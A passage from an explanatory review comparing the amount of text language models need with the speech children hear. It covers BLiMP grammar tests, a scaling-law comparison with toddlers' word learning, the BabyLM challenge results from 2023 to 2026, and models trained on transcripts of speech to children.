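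Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026) provide a closer match in *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*. They trained a 124-million-parameter model with GPT-2's design on 100 million tokens of web text, repeated 20 times, and it scored 74.8%. The 160-million-parameter Pythia model scored about the same after training on 3,000 times as much distinct text, or 150 times as much if every repeat counts. With 10 billion tokens, Renduchintala and Bhatia's model scored 80.1%. Meta's Llama 3 70B, with more than 560 times as many parameters and over 15 trillion tokens, scored 84.2%.

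BLiMP is a poor tool for estimating how much text a model needs, because accuracy rises very slowly with more text in this range. Going from 75% to 80% took a hundred times as much text, so if differences in how two teams run the test shifted scores by five points, the estimate could change by a factor of a hundred.

Average scores also hide the kinds of sentences on which more text does not help. After training on 100 million tokens, Renduchintala and Bhatia's model scored 20.9% on pairs like "Only the people who know Ann have ever complained" and the ungrammatical "The people who only Ann knows have ever complained". This is far below chance, so the model usually chose the wrong sentence. It scored 37.2% on pairs like "It's herself that Mary blames" and the ungrammatical "It's herself that blames Mary". With a hundred times as much text, the score on those pairs was 36.2%, and Llama 3 70B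 scored only 49.6%.

Renduchintala and Bhatia then replaced 1% of the 100 million tokens with stories and articles that another language model had written to include the missing construction. Only about 3,000 sentences contained it. The first score rose to 69.4% and the second to 78.9%, well above Llama's. For the "herself" sentences, about 30 examples were enough to reach 72.3%. Scores rose for eight of the nine constructions they tested, though two of the eight stayed below chance.

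So the amount of text a model needs also depends on how much of that text is relevant to the task. A model may need trillions of words because the construction it hasn't learned rarely appears in them. But the experiment doesn't show that a small model can match a child on 100 million words. The researchers knew which construction the test would check, and the model that wrote the examples had trained on a vast amount of text.

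### Questions that four-year-olds get right

BLiMP compares models with adults, so it doesn't show the age at which a child reaches a given level. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) chose constructions for which developmental psychologists have estimated that age. They trained GPT-2-style models on 10, 30, 50 and 100 million words and tested them with sentence pairs. About three quarters of the words in the three smaller training sets came from transcribed speech.

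One of the constructions is the yes/no question. To turn "The girl who is singing is happy" into a question, a speaker has to move the second "is" to the front. Moving the first gives "Is the girl who singing is happy?" Fewer than one in 300 of the sentences children hear shows which rule is right, but children over about four and a half consistently use the correct one. The models scored 55.7% after 10 million words and 51.9% after 100 million, which is not reliably better than guessing. The original GPT-2, trained on 40 gigabytes of text, or about 7 billion words, scored 78.7%. GPT-5.4, a far larger OpenAI model, scored over 90% on every construction in the test.

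The models did better with "wanna". English speakers say "When do you wanna laugh?" but not "Who do you wanna laugh?", and children judge such sentences as adults do by just under age four. Models trained on 100 million words scored 92.1% on these sentences. The original GPT-2, trained on about 70 times more text, scored 43.6%, probably because "wanna" hardly ever appears in writing.

The table gives rough ratios. They assume that a child takes in 4.6 million words a year and, for BLiMP, that an adult needed at most 185 million words.

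| Task and level | Words a model needs | Words a person needs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP, nine points below adults | 100 million | at most 185 million | at least 0.5 |
| BLiMP, as good as adults | over 30 billion | at most 185 million | over 160 |
| "Wanna", about 90% correct | 50 to 100 million | 18 million | 3 to 6 |
| Yes/no questions, as good as a child of four and a half | over 100 million | 21 million | over 5 |

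All four are far below the 77,000 that comes from dividing totals, although the two rows with "over" have no upper limit.

Yang and colleagues warn against direct numerical comparison between children and models because the two took different tests. In some of the experiments, children had to produce a question, while a model only has to give one ready-made sentence a higher probability than another. Bazin and colleagues report two further objections to testing models with sentence pairs. People can judge a single sentence without seeing a worse version of it, so choosing between two sentences may be an easier test for models. The probability a model gives a sentence also depends heavily on the sentence's meaning, so an odd but grammatical sentence can get a lower probability than a sensible but ungrammatical one.

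### Constant proportional returns

A scaling law expresses these diminishing returns as a formula:

L = E + B / D^β

L is the model's loss, which measures how poorly it predicts the next word on average, and D is the amount of training text. E is the part of the loss that no amount of text can remove, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will say. B and β are constants that researchers estimate from trained models. As D grows, the second term shrinks and the loss falls towards E.

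Frank's August 2026 preprint, *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, fitted the formula to small GPT-2 models trained on between 0.5 million and 24 million words from CHILDES, the archive of recorded conversations with children. A three-year-old has heard roughly 24 million words. Frank measured loss only on 609 words that toddlers commonly learn. The best fit had E = 2.94, B = 312 and β = 0.32, with surprise in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

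The removable part of the loss, B/D^0.32, is about 4.7 nats with 0.5 million words and about 1.4 nats with 24 million. Each doubling of the text multiplies it by 2^−0.32, or 0.80, so going from one million words to two million removes 20% of what is left, as does going from 12 million to 24 million. Frank calls this constant proportional returns. Each doubling takes twice as many additional words as the one before but lowers the loss by fewer nats.

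The formula shows why n depends so strongly on the level. With β = 0.32, halving the removable loss takes 2^(1/0.32), or about nine times as much text, and cutting it to a tenth takes about 1,300 times as much. These figures describe small models and a short list of words, so E and B would not apply to a model trained on ten trillion tokens.

### How children's word learning speeds up

Frank mainly asked whether children learn words in the same way. He used the MacArthur-Bates Communicative Development Inventories, checklists of several hundred words on which parents tick the ones their child says. His sample was 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months, drawn from five datasets in three languages, whose parents had filled in a checklist at least three times.

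Frank's model treats each word as a bucket that gains a drop each time the child hears the word. When the bucket is full, the child can say the word. If all drops are the same size, the child learns at a constant rate. Frank allowed the drops to grow with age and estimated by how much.

In the fitted formula, the odds that a child says a particular word are proportional to her age raised to a power, κ (kappa). Frank assumes that children hear words at a steady rate, about 561,000 a month, so age stands in for the number of words heard. In four sets of recordings, the amount of adult talk barely changed between 8 and 36 months of age, which supports the assumption. An error in the monthly rate would not change κ, because it would multiply every child's total by the same factor.

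When the exponent κ is 1, hearing twice as many words doubles the odds. Suppose a child has a 5% chance of saying a particular word at 18 months, and by 24 months she has heard a third more words. If κ is 1, her chance of saying it rises to 6.6%. If κ is 12, the odds rise 32-fold and the chance is 62%.

| Sample | Children | Exponent, main analysis | Exponent by the method used for models |
|---|---|---|---|
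| American English, Thal | 639 | 11.5 | 10.2 |
| American English, Smith | 152 | 12.9 | 8.2 |
| American English, Marchman | 162 | 10.6 | 6.3 |
| Norwegian | 792 | 13.3 | 7.9 |
| Japanese | 96 | 11.6 | 10.2 |
| GPT-2 models | none | none | 1.16 |

The language models' slopes were close to 1. For each of the 609 words, Frank measured how steeply the model's surprisal fell as training text increased, both during training on the full 24 million words and across 180 models trained on samples of 18 sizes. The median slope was 1.16, and half of the words fell between 0.93 and 1.46. Published results for four other models trained on books and Wikipedia, including BERT and the older LSTM, gave similar values.

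He had measured children and models in different ways, so he also applied the models' method to the proportion of children who said each word at each age (last column of the table). This gave lower exponents, partly because pooling many children smooths out their individual curves, but the lowest is still more than five times the models' value.

A version with the exponent fixed at 1 fitted the children badly. To match the checklists, it had to spread the learning of these words over ages from 5 to 254 months (21 years), whereas parents reported them between 8 and 36 months. When both versions used five of a child's checklists to predict the next, the version with acceleration did better for 92% of 371 Norwegian children. The exponent also held up when Frank dropped the easiest or the hardest words, kept the 36 children he had excluded for implausible jumps in vocabulary, or allowed some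 words to separate children more sharply than others. Estimates for individual children are much less reliable, since most had only three or four checklists.

If Frank is right, the ratio of the text a model needs to the language a child needs for the same vocabulary rises as that vocabulary grows. Each doubling of its text would increase a model's vocabulary by the same proportion, while each doubling of a child's input would increase the child's vocabulary by a larger proportion than the last. A ratio estimated for two-year-olds would then be too low for three-year-olds.

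### What the exponent may be measuring

Frank is the only author of the preprint, and other researchers haven't yet repeated the analysis. He notes that his evidence comes from how well different models fit the data, and that nobody has tested the effect of changing the input.

Parents filling in the checklists may miss a word, or tick one that the child has only repeated. A child also has to be able to pronounce a word before a parent can report it, so the checklists partly measure how fast children learn to speak clearly. A toddler who has understood "spoon" for months and suddenly manages to say it seems to have learned the word quickly. A language model has no such delay between understanding and speaking.

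A more serious problem is that Frank measures different things in children and models. He records whether a child says a word, yes or no, but for models he uses a number that falls gradually as the model sees more text. A yes or no answer can change abruptly even when learning is steady. Suppose toddlers start to say a word after fifty useful hearings, which come at random times and all teach the same amount. Luck largely averages out over fifty hearings, so most toddlers would start to say the word at about the same age. At the age when half of them say it, the odds of saying it would be rising roughly as the 11th power of age, which is within Frank's range.

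The matched method in the table doesn't remove this problem, because it still uses the share of children who say the word. Frank's other evidence is that children seem to need to hear a word fewer times when they learn it later. They may have heard "book" thousands of times before saying it, but a rare word learned at three far fewer times. But this could also happen if some rare words are easier to learn, and the checklists leave out most of the rare words that toddlers don't learn.

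Researchers could separate the two explanations by teaching made-up words to children of different ages and counting how many hearings each child needs. If three-year-olds need far fewer hearings than 18-month-olds to learn equally difficult words, children learn more from each hearing as they get older.

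## What the BabyLM challenges found at 100 million words

Entrants in the BabyLM challenge train models on 100 million words, about a childhood's worth, and make most other choices themselves. In the formula n(s, T), the challenge fixes n and tests how high a level s a model can reach on each task. The best entries come within a few points of a typical adult on grammar. They do little better than guessing on simple questions about the everyday world, and they can't pick up a new task from instructions or examples in a prompt.

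### The text and the tests

Two tracks have run every year since 2023. Strict entries train on up to 100 million words and Strict-Small entries on up to 10 million. Warstadt and colleagues equate 10 million words with the first two to five years of life. At the middle rate of 4.6 million words a year, a child would hear that many in a little over two years. In 2023, 118 of the 162 models competed in the Strict-Small track, which costs the least to train for.

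The organisers supply a corpus that imitates what a child hears and reads. In 2023, film subtitles made up the largest part because fewer than 10 million words of speech to children had been transcribed, too few to fill the corpus. The table compares the 2023 corpus with the one described in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025).

| Source | 2023, millions of words | 2025, millions of words |
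|---|---|---|
| Recorded talk with children (CHILDES) | 4.2 | 29 |
| Conversations between adults | 9.3 | 9 |
| Film and television subtitles | 31.3 | 20 |
| Subtitles of educational videos | 10.2 | none |
| Children's books and stories | 8.8 | 26 |
| Other books | 9.5 | none |
| Simple English Wikipedia | 14.7 | 15 |
| Ordinary Wikipedia | 10.1 | none |

Entrants in the 2023 Strict track had to use the official corpus. Later entrants could replace any of it with other text as long as they kept to the word limit.

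BLiMP has been the main grammar test throughout. The organisers added a supplement on dialogue and questions. For example, a model should predict that the answer to "Can I ...?" begins with "You" rather than "I". They also use tasks from GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of reading tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Entrants fine-tune their models for these tasks by continuing the training on labelled examples of each one. Two weeks before the deadline, the organisers reveal some hidden tests, so that teams can't tailor their models to every test in advance.

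One of the hidden tests in 2023, called MSGS, measured whether a model tends to follow grammatical rules or superficial ones. The model first learns to sort sentences into two groups that fit both kinds of rule. For example, "The big dog barked" is in one group and "A dog barked" in the other, so the rule could be "contains an adjective" (grammatical) or "contains the word 'the'" (superficial). Then it has to sort "A big dog barked" and "The dog barked", for which the two rules give opposite answers. A score of 1 means that the model always followed the grammatical rule, and −1 that it always followed the superficial one.

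### Whether a small model beat Llama 2

Warstadt and colleagues wrote in their abstract that the 2023 winners "outperformed models trained on trillions of words". ELC-BERT, by Lucas Charpentier and David Samuel, won both text-only tracks. The model trained on trillions of words was the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2.

| Model | Training text | BLiMP | Supplement | GLUE | MSGS | Overall |
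|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion tokens | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| RoBERTa | 30 billion words | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| ELC-BERT | 100 million words | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| Boot-BERT, runner-up | 100 million words | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Best of the organisers' baselines | 100 million words | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
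| ELC-BERT | 10 million words | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.66 |
| Best of the organisers' baselines | 10 million words | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

ELC-BERT leads Llama 2 by 0.03 overall, and the whole lead comes from MSGS. BLiMP and its supplement make up half of the overall score, GLUE 30% and MSGS 20%. After weighting, ELC-BERT is ahead by less than 0.01 on the grammar pairs, behind by almost 0.02 on GLUE and ahead by 0.04 on MSGS. Without MSGS, and with the other weights kept in proportion, Llama 2 would have led by 0.82 to 0.81. The organisers report that a wide range of weightings produced the same winners, but that check compared the entries with each other, not with Llama 2.

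The two models were also tested differently on GLUE. ELC-BERT was fine-tuned on labelled examples of each task, while Llama 2 was only given a prompt. Llama 2 still scored six points higher, and fine-tuning would probably have raised its score further.

The organisers removed every test question that contained a word appearing fewer than twice in the 10-million-word corpus. This avoids penalising a model for words it could not have learned, but it also removes the questions on which a larger corpus should help most. The remaining questions test how well each model handles common English words.

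On BLiMP, the entries and the large models score nearly the same. RoBERTa has the highest BLiMP score in Warstadt and colleagues' table, at 0.87, although they write that models of ELC-BERT's type beat both large models on everything except GLUE. They put the best entry about three points below human accuracy. That human figure, a little under 0.9, is the average accuracy of 20 people who each judged 335 pairs. Pooling their answers raises accuracy to 0.96. Bazin and colleagues think the pooled figure may be the more accurate standard, and the best entry was ten points below it.

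ELC-BERT also processed far more than 100 million words, because its developers ran it through the Strict corpus more than 450 times. That comes to about 44 billion words, or 64 times what an ordinary 60-year-old has heard and read. In the small track they made more than 2,000 passes. Llama 2 trained on about 15,000 times as much text as the Strict-track ELC-BERT, but processed only about 35 times as many words. The evidence supports a narrower claim than the abstract makes, which is that rereading 100 million words hundreds of times can teach a model about as much about the grammar of common English words as 1.5 trillion words did.

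### Better designs and a limit on rereading

Much of ELC-BERT's success came from its design, since the organisers' baselines scored ten points lower on BLiMP with the same text. It builds on an earlier model, LTG-BERT, which combines several published improvements to the usual network, including a way of handling a word's identity separately from its position. In ELC-BERT, each layer also learns how much weight to give the output of every earlier layer, whereas an ordinary network adds these outputs together equally.

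The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, came from the same two researchers and changed the training exercise as well. It learns both to predict the next word, as GPT does, and to fill in missing words, as BERT does. It outputs each missing word one position early, where a GPT model would predict it, so one network can do both exercises. It scored 0.81 on BLiMP with 10 million words and 0.86 with 100 million, the best results that Bazin and colleagues found in their review. Both scores are only 0.01 above ELC-BERT's from the year before.

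In 2024, entries that used more computation scored higher, and one way to use more was to make extra passes through the text. Charpentier and colleagues decided that dozens or hundreds of passes were implausible for a child and unfair to teams with little computing power. For 2025 they capped the number of words a model could process, counting repeats, at 1 billion in the main track and 100 million in the small one, enough for ten passes through the full corpus in each. They retrained GPT-BERT within the cap as a baseline.

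The challenges also gave models a human-likeness score, separate from the score for language tasks. It measures how well the probability a model assigns to each word predicts people's reading times, and whether the model learns words in roughly the order children do. It also measures whether the model shares people's preferences among past-tense forms of invented verbs, such as "ved", "veeded" and "vode" for "veed".

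| Model, 2025 | Words of text | Language tasks | Human-likeness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-BERT, both exercises equally | 100 million | 62.7 | 24.2 | 43.5 |
| Simple Diffusion, won on language tasks | 100 million | 58.4 | 12.6 | 35.5 |
| CLASS-IT, won on human-likeness | 100 million | 52.9 | 20.4 | 36.6 |
| GPT-2 | 100 million | 55.4 | 17.1 | 36.2 |
| AMLM-Hard-Decay, won on language tasks | 10 million | 58.3 | 8.4 | 33.3 |
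| AMLM-Hard | 10 million | 58.0 | 26.7 | 42.3 |
| MoEP, won on human-likeness | 10 million | 53.2 | 31.5 | 42.3 |
| GPT-2 | 10 million | 49.1 | 19.8 | 34.5 |

No entry in the main track beat GPT-BERT, which could not win because it was a baseline. CLASS-IT averaged about seven points less and Simple Diffusion eight points less. In the small track, several entries beat the baselines. AMLM, by Lukas Edman and Alexander Fraser, kept GPT-BERT's design but changed which words are hidden during training, so that the model trains more on words it predicts poorly.

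Comparing the two tracks gives the clearest estimate of how much model design matters. AMLM-Hard-Decay, trained on 10 million words, scored 58.3 on the language tasks, while GPT-2, an OpenAI design from 2019, scored 55.4 after training on 100 million. Both were limited to ten passes through their text, so the higher score did not come from more repetition. In 2023 the small ELC-BERT also beat the large baseline with a tenth of the text, but it had processed about ten times as many words, counting repeats.

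The human-likeness score is less trustworthy. The two versions of AMLM in the table differ by 0.3 points on language tasks but by 18 on human-likeness. A study that Warstadt and colleagues gave an award in 2023 found no relationship between models' scores on language tests and how well they predict human reading.

### The 2026 edition

Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) added a track for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese from a combined 100 million words in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*. Because languages need different amounts of text for the same content, they adjusted the count by the number of bytes each one needs. A hundred megabytes of English correspond to about 105 of Dutch and 99 of Chinese. They also cleaned the English corpus after researchers found that it had a higher share of toxic sentences than BERT's training text and that models trained on it produced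 hate speech.

The organizers plan to hold the workshop in Budapest in late October 2026. Until then, the scores come from the public leaderboard and entrants' own papers. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that its own model led the Strict-Small track on 8 September with an overall score of 42.25, compared with 41.80 for the best model from any other team. Yang, Zhu and colleagues credit the research behind their model to an automated research system, Qiushi Engine. Leading the leaderboard is not the same as winning an award, and the gap of about half a point might disappear if the models were trained again.

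The 2026 overall score is the plain average of nine measures, so it can't be set beside the 2025 figures. Two of the nine measure resemblance to people, and their scales are unlike the others. For reading times, the score is the share of the variation left unexplained by word length, frequency and the like that the model's surprise accounts for:

q = (R₁² − R₀²) / (1 − R₀²)

R₀² is the share of variation explained without the model, and R₁² is the share explained with it. If the model raises that share from 20% to 24%, q is 0.04/0.80, or 5 points out of 100. The other measure correlates the order in which the model learns words with the order in which children learn them. It counts as zero if the correlation is not statistically reliable, so a small change in a model can move the score to or from zero. The model with the highest average on the seven language measures, 53.59, came eighth of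 the ten models compared because its average on the two human measures was −3.72.

BLiMP scores have fallen since the organisers limited how many times a model can go through its training text. The ten models that Yang, Zhu and colleagues compare score between 67 and 73, whereas the small-track winners of 2023 and 2024 scored 80 and 81 without a limit. The limit may not explain the whole drop, because the ten were high scorers overall but not necessarily on BLiMP, and the corpus and the selection of test sentences have also changed. The drop is still large, given that a hundred times as much text raised scores by about five points in Renduchintala and Bhatia's experiments.

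Edman and Fraser (2026) report in *Qwenfant* that their model ranked first in the multilingual track when they submitted it, scoring 52.4 against 45.9 for the organisers' baseline. They joined the corpus's short lines into passages of about 512 words, then had another language model shorten each passage to 200 words or fewer and translate the result into Dutch and Chinese. They trained their model on each passage in all three languages in a row. Excluding the hidden tests, joining the lines raised the average score from 39.5 to 45.8, shortening and translating the passages raised it to 48.5, and using a larger network that reads single characters raised it to 50.2. Nearly all of the improvement was on the fine-tuned tasks, while the English score on tests without fine-tuning rose only from 57.8 to 61.4.

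The rules allow this, but it changes what a budget of 100 million words means. Qwen2.5, a commercial model trained on a far larger corpus, did the shortening and translating. The small model benefited from Qwen2.5's training in Dutch and Chinese through the translations, but that training didn't count towards the limit. Children similarly learn from parents who have decades of experience with language, but parents don't compress what they say into dense, parallel text.

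Early results suggest that the findings on grammar are not peculiar to English. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best leaderboard scores on 6 May were 80.75% on the English BLiMP, 81.70% on its Dutch counterpart and 78.60% on the Chinese one. The Dutch and Chinese models were each trained on about 50 million words. The paper's own French model scored 85.97% on a test of Quebec French. The tests contain different constructions and may differ in difficulty, so the order of the languages means little. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) describes a separate contest with 18 teams, in which the winning model takes the structure of Chinese writing into account.

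### Ordering, pictures and teachers

The most popular approach in 2023, tried in some form by 13 of the 31 teams, was to train the model on easy text first and harder text later. Teams sorted sentences by length, by how common their words were or by how complex their grammar was, and some gradually enlarged the vocabulary. Most saw no consistent improvement. One team tested many such orderings with careful controls and found that none brought widespread improvement, and the organisers gave it an award for the negative result. Ordering was again the most popular approach in 2025, and the best scores again came from changes to the network or the training task.

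Setting the difficulty according to the model's own errors has worked better. AMLM, for example, selects the words to train on based on what the model currently predicts badly. Bazin and colleagues count this as a sort of ordering too, though a parent who simplifies her speech does the opposite, making it easier for the child.

Teams that used pictures had little success. In 2024 no entry beat the organisers' own models for text with images, and in 2025 the organisers received only one model, which averaged 19.9 against 31.1 for the better baseline. On the language tasks the two image baselines scored 54.7 and 55.8, almost the same as GPT-2's 55.4 on text alone. This is weak evidence that seeing doesn't help with language, because the images were mostly captioned photographs that a separately trained network had already converted into numbers. Charpentier and colleagues accept that this arrangement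 may have held the models back. A paper on another attempt at the same track, in the *Proceedings of the First BabyLM Workshop*, reports that its image-text models beat earlier baselines but that such models remain worse than text-only ones on tests of language.

In 2025 the organisers let teams use a larger model as a teacher. In their own example, a GPT-2 student completed a passage from its first half, and the teacher, Llama 3.1, corrected the completion for grammar, coherence and relevance. The student then trained on the corrected passage and learned to favour the correction over its own version. It scored 54.1 on the language tasks, compared with 55.4 for the same type of network trained on plain text, and 20.4 on human-likeness, compared with 17.1. The winning entry, in which the teacher marked the student's stories for coherence, readability and creativity, averaged 37.6 across the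 two measures, only 0.3 points above the organisers' example and almost six below GPT-BERT.

For 2026, Choshen and colleagues dropped the separate tracks for training with pictures and with teacher models, partly because few teams had entered. Entrants may still use either method in the main tracks. The teacher experiments tested only one narrow form of interaction, in which the student model received feedback on text it had generated from the organisers' prompts. The student generated no questions of its own, and the teacher had no information about what the student had yet to learn.

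### What the models did not learn

Since 2024 the tests have included EWoK, a set of paired sentences about everyday physical and social facts. A model should assign a sentence a higher probability in a context that makes it true than in one that makes it false. Guessing gives a score of 0.5, and models in 2025 scored from about 0.47 to 0.58. Scores rose a little with training.

The 2026 tests gave a similar result at 10 million words. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists Global PIQA, which tests knowledge of how people use and handle everyday objects, as that year's hidden task. Guessing scores 37.5 on the English questions, and the ten models that Yang, Zhu and colleagues compare scored between 36.1 and 40.7. On a test of tracking where an object has been moved, the same ten models scored between 17 and 29. Guessing would score 20 on the 2025 version of that test, which had five answer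 choices.

These results agree with Zhang and colleagues' finding that models learn grammar early and common sense only after billions of words. The BabyLM teams improved the grammar a model learns from 100 million words, but four years of entries have brought little improvement in common sense. Children who have heard about that many words know where a key is after somebody moves it, mostly from looking.

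In-context learning has also failed to appear. In 2023 the organisers first tested their baselines on GLUE with prompts alone. The baselines often did no better than chance, so the challenge relies on fine-tuning. Charpentier and colleagues tried again in 2025 with the same result. They cite work by Olsson and colleagues on induction heads, network components that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. A network needs these to learn from its prompt, and they form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. The 2025 cap of 1 billion words is about 1.3 billion tokens, so an entry within the cap would stop training before they form. ELC-BERT processed many times more in 2023 by training on the same text repeatedly, but the organisers report prompting results only for their baselines, and it is not known whether repeated text can take the place of new text here.

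GLUE scores are less useful for comparing BabyLM models with people because the models don't learn in context. A twelve-year-old can answer yes-or-no questions about a passage as soon as someone explains the task, but a BabyLM model must be trained separately for each such task, with up to 10,000 labelled examples under the 2025 rules. A GLUE score close to a person's therefore shows that 100 million words are a good basis for further training, not that the model understands instructions as the child does.

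Another paper that won an award in 2025 compared the models directly with children on conversation. Its test contains replies that follow the ordinary expectations of conversation, such as being relevant and saying neither too much nor too little, and replies that break them. Models trained on more text did better, but those trained on 100 million words did much worse than children.

### Whether a BabyLM learns like a child

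In September 2026, Bazin and colleagues criticized the challenge as a way of studying how infants learn syntax. They object first that researchers have not agreed on what a child-like corpus contains and that entrants are free to build their own. GPT-BERT won in 2024 with a mixture of equal parts BabyLM corpus, web pages selected for educational value, and Cosmopedia, a collection of textbook-style writing generated by a language model. Only about 19% of the mixture was transcribed speech and 10% speech to children. AMLM, which won the small track a year later, trained on no speech to children. The label "speech to children" is also loose, because a good part of CHILDES is what the children said. The children's own words probably account for some of the 29 million given that label in the 2025 corpus, since Warstadt and colleagues had found fewer than 10 million words of speech to children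 two years earlier.

The objection to repeated passes still applies under the 100-million-word cap. An entry that makes ten passes through its training data processes a billion words, more than an ordinary person has heard and read by the age of 60.

The highest-scoring models in Bazin and colleagues' review fill in blanks, a type the reviewers consider unsuited to studying children. The best model that only predicts the next word, GPT-2, scored 0.75 on BLiMP after training on 100 million words, while ELC-BERT scored 0.80 after training on 10 million. This objection is somewhat weaker after the 2025 results, in which a version of GPT-BERT that was trained mainly to predict the next word, and was tested that way, scored 60.2 on the language tasks. It scored three points below the best blank-filling version and five above GPT-2.

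Some psycholinguists and philosophers have cited language models as a refutation of Chomsky's argument from the poverty of the stimulus. Bazin and colleagues reply that the BabyLM results don't support this. No model trained on 100 million words or fewer has consistently reached human accuracy, which they set loosely at 90%, on any of the grammar tests they reviewed. The models do worst on the rare constructions that Chomsky's argument is about, such as the questions that four-year-olds get right. The failures don't prove his case either, since a better design could still succeed. The BabyLM organisers have never claimed a refutation.

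The critique mainly weakens BabyLM as a model of children. The engineering results don't depend on that comparison, because getting the same score from a tenth of the text is useful whether or not children learn that way. To support a claim about children, the corpus and the repetition would have to resemble a child's experience, and making them more like it ought to change what the model learns. Bazin and colleagues find that the share of speech in the corpus has no consistent effect on scores. Other researchers have tested this more directly by training models on recordings from children's homes.

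## Models trained on the language of real children

Children may need so few words because the words they hear are especially good for learning, or because they learn more from the same words than a model does. Researchers can test the first explanation by training one copy of a network on speech to children and another on the same number of words from other sources. If the explanation is right, the first copy should do better.

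### Five corpora of the same size

Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024), in *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*, compared language models trained on five texts of about 29 million words each. One was the English part of CHILDES, the archive of recorded talk with children. Another, TinyDialogues, was a set of conversations that GPT-4 wrote, each including a child aged 2, 5, 10 or 15. The others were film and television subtitles, Wikipedia, and a sample of the BabyLM corpus. The researchers trained both GPT-2, which predicts the next word, and RoBERTa, which fills in blanks, on each text.

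They tested grammar with Zorro, a set of sentence pairs like BLiMP's but limited to words typical of speech to children. They tested meaning by checking how closely the model's word similarity scores matched people's ratings, where 0 is no match and 1 is a perfect match.

| Training text | GPT-2, grammar | GPT-2, word similarity | RoBERTa, grammar | RoBERTa, word similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
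| CHILDES | 78.3% | 0.24 | 58.4% | 0.14 |
| TinyDialogues | 78.5% | 0.42 | 78.5% | 0.27 |
| Wikipedia | 78.2% | 0.32 | 60.8% | 0.34 |
| Subtitles | 81.0% | 0.38 | 62.6% | 0.20 |
| BabyLM sample | 82.9% | 0.42 | 59.4% | 0.30 |

Models trained on speech to children scored at or near the bottom in every comparison. Among the GPT-2 models, the one trained on the mixed BabyLM text did best on grammar and tied for best on meaning.

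The comparison is a little unfair to CHILDES, because its 29 million words include speaker labels and other notes, as well as what the children said. About 90% of it comes from conversations with children aged two to five, and the average utterance is about four words long. TinyDialogues has longer and tidier sentences on more varied subjects, and GPT-4 could write them only because it had trained on a vast amount of text.

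Feng and colleagues also tested whether the order of the training text matters. A child hears simple talk first and harder talk later, so they sorted the CHILDES conversations by the child's age and trained GPT-2 on them in five blocks, starting with the youngest. The model scored 75.6% on grammar in this order, 77.6% when they started with the oldest, and 76.9% in random order. These differences are no larger than chance variation between training runs. Age order made no difference with TinyDialogues either.

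When they instead shuffled the utterances within each conversation, models trained on CHILDES scored lower. They attribute this to the short utterances in CHILDES, since four words often mean little without the utterances before and after. Scores hardly fell for models trained on TinyDialogues, which has about 13 words per utterance. But even with CHILDES, grammar scores fell by only one point for GPT-2 and about two for RoBERTa, so the evidence that local order matters for grammar is weak. The two corpora differed more clearly on word similarity.

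Feng and colleagues conclude that the child's advantage probably comes from a better way of learning rather than better data. Their results show that transcripts of speech to children are not especially useful to these networks. Bazin and colleagues describe a study by Padovani and others that supports this, in which GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of either CHILDES or Wikipedia scored the same on BLiMP. But this speech could still help children more than it helps models. Bazin and colleagues suggest that children may respond to something networks can't pick up, such as whether the speaker is their caregiver.

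Evidence from children is mixed. Foushee and Srinivasan found that Tseltal infants learned words although adults rarely spoke to them, but studies of English learners have found that speech addressed to the child helps much more than overheard speech.

Changing the model can also raise scores without changing the training text. In *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap*, Liu and Kim (2026) trained GPT-2 on 50 million words and found that it judged relative clauses correctly 88% of the time when the words were common but only 48% when they were rare. When they let the model look up similar passages from its training text, its accuracy on the rare-word clauses rose to 65%.

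### One family at a time

CHILDES combines many studies and many children, whereas a child learns from one household. Feng, Tan and Frank (2026), in *Baby Scale*, therefore trained a separate model on the transcripts of each of 20 English-speaking families. The transcripts come from BabyView, a collection of videos from cameras that children aged 6 to 36 months wore at home. The amount per family ranges from about 1,000 to about 725,000 tokens, and the total is 2.8 million. In the middle case, a child hears 725,000 tokens in at most two months and 2.8 million in roughly half a year.

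The table shows the results for the larger of their two GPT-2 models. The third test, COMPS, checks whether a model applies the properties of a category to an invented word. If a "wug" is a kind of bird, for example, it should have feathers. Guessing gives 50% on every test except word similarity.

| Training text | Tokens | Grammar (Zorro) | Word similarity | Inherited properties (COMPS) | Everyday facts (EWoK) |
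|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One family, average | 142,000 | 55.2% | 0.05 | 50.1% | 50.2% |
| Largest family | 726,000 | 58.1% | 0.04 | 50.2% | 50.1% |
| All 20 families | 2.8 million | 67.1% | 0.15 | 50.5% | 50.1% |

The models' grammar scores improved steadily with more training text, and their word similarity scores improved a little. Their scores on everyday facts did not improve, which is unsurprising at this scale because BabyLM entries trained on up to 100 million words barely beat guessing on the same test. Feng and colleagues suggest that talk at home may contain too little about the wider world, and that books and outings might supply what is missing.

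To test larger amounts of text, the researchers used samples of TinyDialogues ranging from 10 million to 200 million words. Scores on all four tests rose by about the same amount each time the text doubled. The researchers think the invented dialogues may be richer than real talk with children. But the smallest TinyDialogues sample was more than three times the size of all the family transcripts together, so the comparison can't show whether the kind of text or the amount made the difference. Models may learn little about meaning from their first few million words, whatever the source.

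Models trained on speech from different families differed by several points in their scores, even when the families talked similar amounts. Some of this difference is noise, because grammar scores varied by two or three points when the same model was trained five times on the same family's speech. Combining speech from several families while keeping the total at about 730,000 tokens did not consistently help.

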